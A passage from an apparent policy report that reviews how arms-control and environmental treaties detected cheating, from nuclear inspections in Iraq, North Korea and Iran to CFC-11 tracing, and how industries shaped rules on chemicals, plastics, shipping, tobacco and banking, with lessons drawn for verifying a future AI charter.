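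The inspections resemble an audit. A government declares its nuclear sites and material, and operators record what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare those records with what they count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras between visits. The agency aims to notice within a month if enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb goes missing, because a state could turn either into a weapon within weeks. As in the repeated game, detection helps only if it comes before the cheater has gained a lasting lead.

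During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Their audits covered declared material, so they missed Iraq's secret work on enriching uranium, some of it in other buildings at the same complex. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes and give them up. That June, inspectors acting on American intelligence photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme over the following years. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended it in 1991.

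The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must also report uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and sample dust and soil for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying its terms in 2021.

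In North Korea, the inspectors themselves found the first sign of cheating. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on that request.

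North Korea suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared in January 2003 that it had left the treaty. The treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them repeatedly until 2017, but the programme continued. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

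### Iran and the use of force

In 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Inspectors followed up and found breaches. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran ignored its demands (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

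The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions and capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent. After the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, Iran gradually enriched uranium far above that cap. By June 2025 it held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent; weapons-grade uranium is enriched to roughly 90 per cent. If all of the stock was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its measure for one weapon, so the stock could have supplied about ten after further enrichment.

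The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The finding concerned Iran's failure, during a years-long investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the board's finding authorised these attacks. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

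The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors knowing much less than before. On 12 June Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the bombing prevented an inspection planned for the next day. The IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). It withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

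A second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. From then until November, inspectors entered only one Iranian facility, the power reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA thinks that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, but it has not been able to track the stock for about 18 months. It wrote in its November report that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This means that verification has failed, but it is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

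Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets its conditions. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The attacks may therefore have delayed any weapon considerably, but they have also given Iran an argument against inspection that Russia and China support. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) describes a joint statement in which the three governments said inspections could fully resume only with credible guarantees against further attack.

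### The Security Council veto

The IAEA can report a breach but cannot punish it. Only the Security Council can order UN sanctions or authorise force, and any permanent member can veto either. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and on North Korea until 2017. By 2026 their votes and their relations with the United States had both changed.

The drafters of the 2015 Iran deal had foreseen the veto and designed a procedure, called snapback, to stop it from blocking the return of sanctions. Any participant could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with vetoes of their own. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned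 on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

Russia and China say the procedure was invalid because the United States had abandoned the deal and the Europeans had violated it. They say the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when the Council resolution behind the deal was due to expire. They have also obstructed enforcement. The Council's committee on the Iran sanctions has no chair and cannot work. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor violations. In September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

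Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. But a state that wants to trade with Iran can cite the Russian and Chinese view, and no UN panel will report on its shipments. France may look for monitors outside the UN. One model is the group of countries that took over monitoring sanctions on North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel there in 2024, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

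Eight days before the September veto, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted for the resolution, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, expected Russia and China to block any action and so called the move "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

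### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total. Inspectors monitored the destruction at each site until the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

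Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012 for destroying their stocks, the United States by 11 years. Other members tolerated the delay because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive, and inspectors could see the stocks shrinking. The case fits Chayes and Chayes's account of breaches caused by limited capacity rather than bad faith.

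The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another member. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The suspected state could retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. It can also negotiate over access for several days after inspectors arrive and cover equipment that it considers unrelated to chemical weapons.

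Syria joined the convention only under threat of military force. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb government targets. Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal that averted the bombing. Under the deal, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let other countries take them away for destruction.

But Syria had not given up everything. International investigators found that its government used sarin again in April 2017 and chlorine in several other attacks. They relied on evidence from samples, victims and witnesses, which a hidden stock would not have provided. In autumn 2017, Russia vetoed extending the investigators' mandate. The United States struck a Syrian airbase in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck several chemical sites in 2018.

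Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto, gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights as a member. Neither step got Syria to disclose everything. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit suspected sites. It also helped the IAEA settle old questions about Assad's nuclear activities, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

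### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, open for signature since 1972, has 187 members and no inspectors. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 2024 a unit with three full-time staff handled these reports. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, had a veto there and ran the largest known secret biological weapons programme.

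According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Much of the work took place in institutes that also had a civilian purpose, such as developing vaccines.

An accident almost exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but without access to the site they could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, went to the United States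 in 1992.

Biopreparat's first defector left sixteen years, or 64 quarters, after the programme began. The illustrative agreement in the repeated game could withstand a lag of at most six quarters. Even after the defection, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately rather than demanding sanctions, because they also wanted its cooperation on nuclear arms and on ending the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to foreign visits, but these ended within a few years, and the visitors never gained access to the main military laboratories.

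Wasil and colleagues blame the long concealment on the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. Inspectors would have made concealment harder, but it is unclear how much harder. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in early 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but the staff had had time to clear away evidence and denied everything. Members later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but talks on a protocol collapsed in 2001.

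### American and Soviet missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each sent inspectors to count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and make short-notice visits to former bases. Inspectors also kept a continuous watch outside one missile factory in each country. These inspection rights expired in 2001, although the ban had no end date.

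In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if a missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American officials later said they thought Russia had used this exception to hide the breach. Russia had tested the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher, they said, and then over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that the treaty banned.

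Russia said that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, and in 2019 it displayed a launch canister, but viewing the canister could not establish the missile's range. NATO governments accepted the American finding, but the evidence was mostly secret, so others could not check the finding independently. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including deploying launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned cruise missiles.

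The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after spending five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance through diplomacy and limited sanctions. China was not a member and had built many missiles of the banned type, which gave the United States a separate reason to leave.

Long-range weapons came under separate treaties. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, combined inspections with satellite monitoring, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint commission settled disputes in private. New START, in force from 2011, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their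 design. They could therefore check compliance without learning how the weapons worked. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of separation makes agreements possible.

The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States stopped sharing some data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but they could no longer check each other's warheads on site.

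New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not allow a second renewal. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year. President Trump never formally replied, according to Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was grossly violating it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

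Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. China refuses to negotiate while it has an estimated 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. By August there was no dialogue on a successor treaty, a source told Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

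### What made cheating visible and limits last

| Regime | Main duty | Means of checking | Breaches and how others found them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Non-nuclear states forgo the bomb | Declarations, material accounts, inspections | Iraq: post-war inspections. North Korea: samples. Iran: exiles, then inspectors | Sanctions; disarmament in Iraq; withdrawal by North Korea; attacks on Iran |
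| Chemical weapons | Destroy stocks and never use them | Inspectors at destruction sites and chemical plants | Syria: evidence from attacks | Suspended rights and air strikes; disclosure under a new government |
| Biological weapons | Forgo the weapons | Self-reporting, no inspectors | Soviet Union: defectors | Admission and brief foreign visits, no UN sanctions |
| US–Russian missiles | Ban or limit missiles and warheads | Counts, inspections, satellites | 9M729: American intelligence. New START: Russia openly refused inspections | American exit from INF; New START expired without a successor |

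Routine inspections alone exposed few of these breaches. They came closest in North Korea, where sampling revealed the discrepancy before satellite images added to the suspicion. Elsewhere, the first strong evidence came from a war, an exiled opposition group, defectors, victims or spies. Intelligence was most useful when inspectors could follow it up, because other governments could trust an inspector's account more readily than a rival's accusation.

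Inspectors and spies could more easily detect objects that were large and took time to build. In 1983 American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Satellite images could not have distinguished a vaccine plant from a biological weapons plant with the same certainty.

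The inspected government's cooperation mattered even more. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors then spent about two years checking its records and material and found no sign that anything was missing. Inspectors had a similar legal right to information in Iran, but Iran has kept them out of its damaged plants.

The missile treaties worked best while Washington and Moscow both wanted limits. Each could threaten to resume building if the other cheated, as in the repeated game, and each saved money by building less. Once the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal changed what they wanted, inspection rights and decades of practice did not keep the last treaty, New START, in force. It still limited both arsenals for 15 years, although no inspections took place for nearly six of them.

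These cases cannot show how often such treaties work. They are famous largely because something went wrong, and a secret programme that was never discovered would not appear among them. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never been caught seeking a bomb, but many would not have wanted one anyway. Wasil and colleagues also chose their five agreements for relevance to AI rather than at random. The cases are more useful for showing which weaknesses cheating governments exploited.

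### Where AI differs

The missile treaties limited forces that governments owned and commanded. Companies develop most frontier AI, so a government would first have to find out what its own firms were doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since members must pass laws that bind private firms, and OPCW inspectors visit commercial plants. But those plants mostly make ordinary products, so giving up chemical weapons costs their owners little, whereas a limit on training would restrict what an AI company sells.

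Destruction is also harder to verify for software. Inspectors who watched the United States burn or neutralise its nerve agent knew that agent was gone, but a company could delete a forbidden model in front of them and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere. The nuclear regime has a related problem. Nobody can confiscate the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so the regime controls the scarce material needed to make one. The closest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and large data centres, which inspectors can count.

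Counting chips would not show what they were being used for. Nuclear inspectors can learn a good deal about the purpose of uranium by measuring its enrichment, because most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent, while a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. No agreed measurement separates a safe civilian AI model from a dangerous one, and the same model may help one user design a medicine and another attack a computer network. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, therefore examines how to turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that a foreign government could check.

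## International rules that organised industry and finance resisted

Much of a charter's burden would fall on private firms. Governments have made international rules for private industry before, on chemicals, ships, tobacco and banking. Some industries came to support the rules, while others helped to weaken or stop them. Public records usually show what firms asked for and what governments then did, but they rarely prove that the firms' requests caused the decision, because governments often had their own reasons for it.

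### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. At the time, the American company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont went from opposing regulation to supporting it.

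DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers reacted sooner. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and the US government later banned most such uses. European governments rejected that approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. They were left with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained available.

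In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. The environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits.

By then it earned little from the older CFCs. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill and capital to make them. Manufacturers of refrigerators could accept the price because the gas was a small part of their costs. But the market for substitutes would not exist until governments restricted CFCs.

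The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it but wanted 20 to 30 years for a complete transition, while American regulators wanted ten. In early March 1988 the company told US senators that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", a statement that Greenpeace quotes in its campaign paper *Du Pont*. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, that a late change of position was better than none.

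DuPont's change of position is documented, but its motive is partly a guess. The company later told Congress that it had acted on a new scientific report. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as explaining that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Smith (1998) observes that the company gave different audiences different reasons, which makes its real strategy hard to establish. Profit explains why DuPont could afford to change, but it explains the timing less well, since the company had known of substitutes for years and had shelved them.

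The protocol also made it costly for a country to stay outside. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993, and later banned imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A producer that moved to a non-member country to escape the limits would therefore lose its customers in member countries. Every UN member has since joined the protocol.

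This fits the argument of Barrett and Nordhaus that outside penalties can keep many countries in a treaty. But money was an inducement as well as the trade ban. Rich members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of giving up CFCs, and China and India joined only after that.

### Tracing illegal CFC-11

Members had to end CFC production by 2010, and their reports to the UN indicated that they had. NOAA (2021), the US government's atmospheric research agency, describes how scientists found evidence of new production anyway. Two networks measure CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys it, so they can calculate from these measurements how much is entering the air. If production had ended, the decline in concentrations should have accelerated, but by 2013 it was slowing.

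To find the source, scientists used wind records to trace polluted air that reached two monitoring sites in eastern Asia. Much of it came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of a raw material for CFC-11, and of another gas that factories usually make alongside CFC-11, rose and fell much as CFC-11 emissions did, which suggested new production rather than leaks from old equipment.

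| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China produced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. It also accounted for about 60 per cent of the later fall, plus or minus 30 points. Scientists have not located the source of the rest, because large areas have no monitoring stations nearby.

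Inside Climate News reports in *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* that researchers announced the global rise in CFC-11 emissions in 2018, and that China then cracked down on producers. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say only that action by the Chinese government and industry may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Air samples could not show who ran the factories or whether local officials knew about them.

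The case supports Chayes and Chayes's view that some breaches come from a government's failure to control its own firms. It also shows the value of evidence that doesn't depend on the accused country's records. But about five years passed between the slowdown and the public announcement. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay because it thins and recovers slowly, whereas a dangerous AI system might do its damage much sooner.

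### Why chemical makers accepted inspectors and drug makers did not

The American chemical industry helped governments write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its trade association advised negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The industry had a reputation to repair, because Iraq had built its chemical weapons programme partly with materials and equipment from Western suppliers.

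The convention also restricts trade with non-members in some chemicals that have both military and civilian uses. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Little evidence shows how much the association's well-documented support affected the vote, and the Clinton administration also campaigned hard for ratification and accepted 28 conditions from senators.

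The drug industry took the opposite view of inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. During talks on a protocol in the 1990s, the main American association of drug companies objected to routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions. Its members feared that inspectors would reveal trade secrets or that a visit would make a company look guilty. A chemical company can cover equipment and still let inspectors test for a forbidden chemical, but a drug company may have spent years developing the microbe that makes its product, and a competitor could grow more from one living sample.

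The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not reliably expose cheating but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The industry shared the concern about business information, so it is reasonable to infer that companies influenced the American position, though it is much less certain that they decided the outcome.

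The US government had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American research on defence against biological weapons, including a small germ factory that officials had built from commercial equipment. The Bush administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol that year, which suggests that it might have opposed the biological weapons protocol without any lobbying.

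Inspections would expose AI companies to a greater risk of theft than drug makers face. An inspector who copied a finished model's files would have the product itself, whereas someone who stole a microbe would still need a factory. Companies might therefore accept a charter's tests more readily if inspectors could run a model but not copy it.

### The plastics treaty

In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. Manufacturers make most plastic from oil and gas, so a limit on plastic production would reduce the sales of oil exporters and chemical companies.

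The opponents first challenged the voting rules. At the 2023 Paris session of the plastics treaty talks, Saudi Arabia, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, objected to a rule that let a two-thirds majority decide when countries could not reach consensus. Negotiators spent two of their five days on this dispute and left it unresolved, according to Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*. Because they never used the rule, any determined minority could block a text. The lawyer David Azoulay told Dialogue Earth that even the possibility of a vote makes countries compromise, because nobody wants to lose one.

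Talks on a plastic pollution treaty collapsed in Geneva in August 2025. A coalition of 74 countries wanted binding duties, including cuts in plastic production. A group around Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted a treaty about collecting and recycling waste. In *How big oil blocked a plastic pollution treaty*, Angus counts 234 lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries at the talks, some of them members of national delegations, and 60 representatives of packaging and consumer goods companies.

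Angus is a campaigner, and his count shows who attended but not what each person asked for or achieved. Several of the consumer goods companies he presents as allies of the oil exporters, including Nestlé and Coca-Cola, belonged to a business coalition that publicly asked for binding global rules. These companies buy plastic and sell in many countries, so one standard may suit them better than dozens. Saudi Arabia and Russia would have known without lobbyists that limits on plastic would hurt their oil revenue.

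Delegations resumed work on the plastics treaty in 2026 under a new chair, Julio Cordano, in informal meetings that some observers complained they could not attend (Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argued that Cordano's August text weakened, bracketed or removed every provision on the scale of production (Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*). Cordano replied in an interview that the text was informal and that countries would decide its contents (Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty*).

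A revised version in December excluded hydrocarbons from the treaty's scope, according to Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*. Negotiators are due to meet again in Nairobi in March 2027, so the outcome is still undecided.

### The shipping framework

Shipping causes nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, 63 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, backed a draft called the Net-Zero Framework. It set two targets, one stricter than the other, for the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. A ship that missed the stricter target would have to buy "remedial units", and it would pay more if it also missed the looser one. The money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping, partly in developing countries.

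Much of the industry wanted the framework. Seven national shipowners' associations, including those of Japan, Norway and Singapore, urged governments to adopt it in a statement published by Marine Link (*Seven Shipping Associations Call for IMO Adoption of NZF*, 2025). They feared that without it, different regions would impose different rules. Britain and the European Union already had their own, so their shipowners faced stricter requirements than many competitors. The International Chamber of Shipping, the industry's main global body, also supported it.

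Some shipowners opposed the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework as drafted. In *Grave concern about the IMO NZF as currently defined* (2025), owners of more than 1,200 vessels, including the tanker company Frontline and Saudi Arabia's national shipping company, Bahri, asked for fundamental changes before adoption. They argued that the targets tightened too fast and that clean fuels would be scarce. They estimated that by 2040 shipping alone would need about half of the world's expected capacity to produce low-carbon hydrogen. They said many owners would then simply pay the charges, which small firms could least afford. Tanker owners also earn their income from carrying oil, although the statement does not give this as a reason.

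The most forceful opposition came from the US government. A week before the October vote, three cabinet secretaries said the United States was considering sanctions on officials, visa restrictions and a ban on the ships of countries that supported the plan (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025). Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay. The proposal passed by 57 votes to 49, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

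The threats and the vote are on record, but it is unknown how many votes the threats changed. The Maritime Executive reported that some supporters might have regarded a delay as a victory, because the framework could have lost an immediate vote. Even after a narrow win, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could still have overturned the decision by objecting in writing. Liberia, which registers a large share of the world's ships, opposed the framework. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping interests, had threatened to break with the rest of the European Union.

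The dispute continued in March 2026, when the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). Liberia and Japan promoted versions without a compulsory carbon price, and Greek shipowners offered to work with them (Lin, *Greek shipowners work with Japan, Liberia on new IMO bunker rules*, 2026). By May the International Chamber of Shipping thought that many governments could not adopt the framework without further changes, and it promised ideas for a compromise (Marine Link, *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework*, 2026).

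In December governments postponed the decision again and approved a weaker text as a basis for negotiation. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text starts with one target instead of two and leaves its level open. It also lets a company that misses the target invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, so the company could profit from missing it. Even if governments agree in 2027, the rules could not enter into force until 2029, and ships might not have to meet them until 2030 (Arasu and McDermott, 2026, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*).

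The shipping case suggests that an AI charter might not succeed even if the leading companies asked for one. The main shipping trade body and some of the largest carriers wanted a common emissions rule, but the United States threatened countries that supported it.

### Keeping tobacco companies out of policy

Companies can influence a negotiation from inside a government's delegation. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap reported that 31 per cent of the national delegations at one IMO environmental meeting included business representatives. The IMO's head replied that each country chooses its own delegates, according to The Loadstar. Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks* describes similar representation at later closed meetings.

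Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention is unusually direct about industry influence. It obliges members to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Governments negotiated it after American lawsuits in the 1990s had made millions of internal company documents public. In 2000 an inquiry for the World Health Organization (WHO) used such documents to show that companies had paid supposedly independent experts and tried to turn other UN agencies against the WHO's tobacco work.

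Members adopted guidelines on Article 5.3 in 2008. Under these guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and should do so openly. Governments should also refuse partnerships with the industry, keep people who work for it off their delegations, and apply the same rules to tobacco companies they own. The last recommendation is awkward in China, where the state tobacco monopoly also regulates the industry.

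The guidelines are not legally binding, and companies found ways around them. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris documents about a campaign to influence the convention's meetings. One aim was to get governments to send more officials from trade and finance ministries, who might care less about health. Philip Morris said its dealings with governments were proper. The documents prove that the company tried to influence delegations, but they don't show what the convention would have achieved without the campaign. There is also no good estimate of how much lobbying Article 5.3 has prevented.

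Philip Morris brought legal challenges under investment treaties against Australia's plain cigarette packs and Uruguay's health warnings. It lost both cases, but New Zealand delayed its own plain packs while it waited for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's law.

Copying Article 5.3 in full would work badly for AI. Its guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health, whereas AI regulators need developers' knowledge and access to their models. Governments could still disclose their meetings with AI companies and keep company staff off their delegations.

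### Banks and the Basel capital rules

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders stand to lose before its lenders do. A bank with $100 of loans and $8 of capital can absorb $8 of losses. Shareholders often prefer less capital because the same profit is then a higher return. A profit of $1 is a return of 12.5 per cent on $8 of capital, but 10 per cent on $10.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets common minimum capital levels for banks. Its standards have no legal force until members write them into their own rules. American banks had complained that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. When the US Congress demanded in 1983 that American banks strengthen their capital, it also told regulators to seek similar standards abroad. In 1988 the Committee agreed on a minimum of 8 per cent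 of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

In 2004 the Basel Committee let large banks use their own models to estimate some risks, as the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for big banks, had wanted. Regulators had also come to think the old risk categories were too crude, so the decision does not prove that the banks had captured them.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Committee prepared to raise the requirements. The Institute estimated in 2010 that the reforms could reduce output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by about 3 per cent by 2015. An official study estimated the loss at about 0.2 per cent for each percentage point of extra capital. The two estimates covered different reforms, but the gap was wide enough to show why regulators should not rely on an industry's figures alone.

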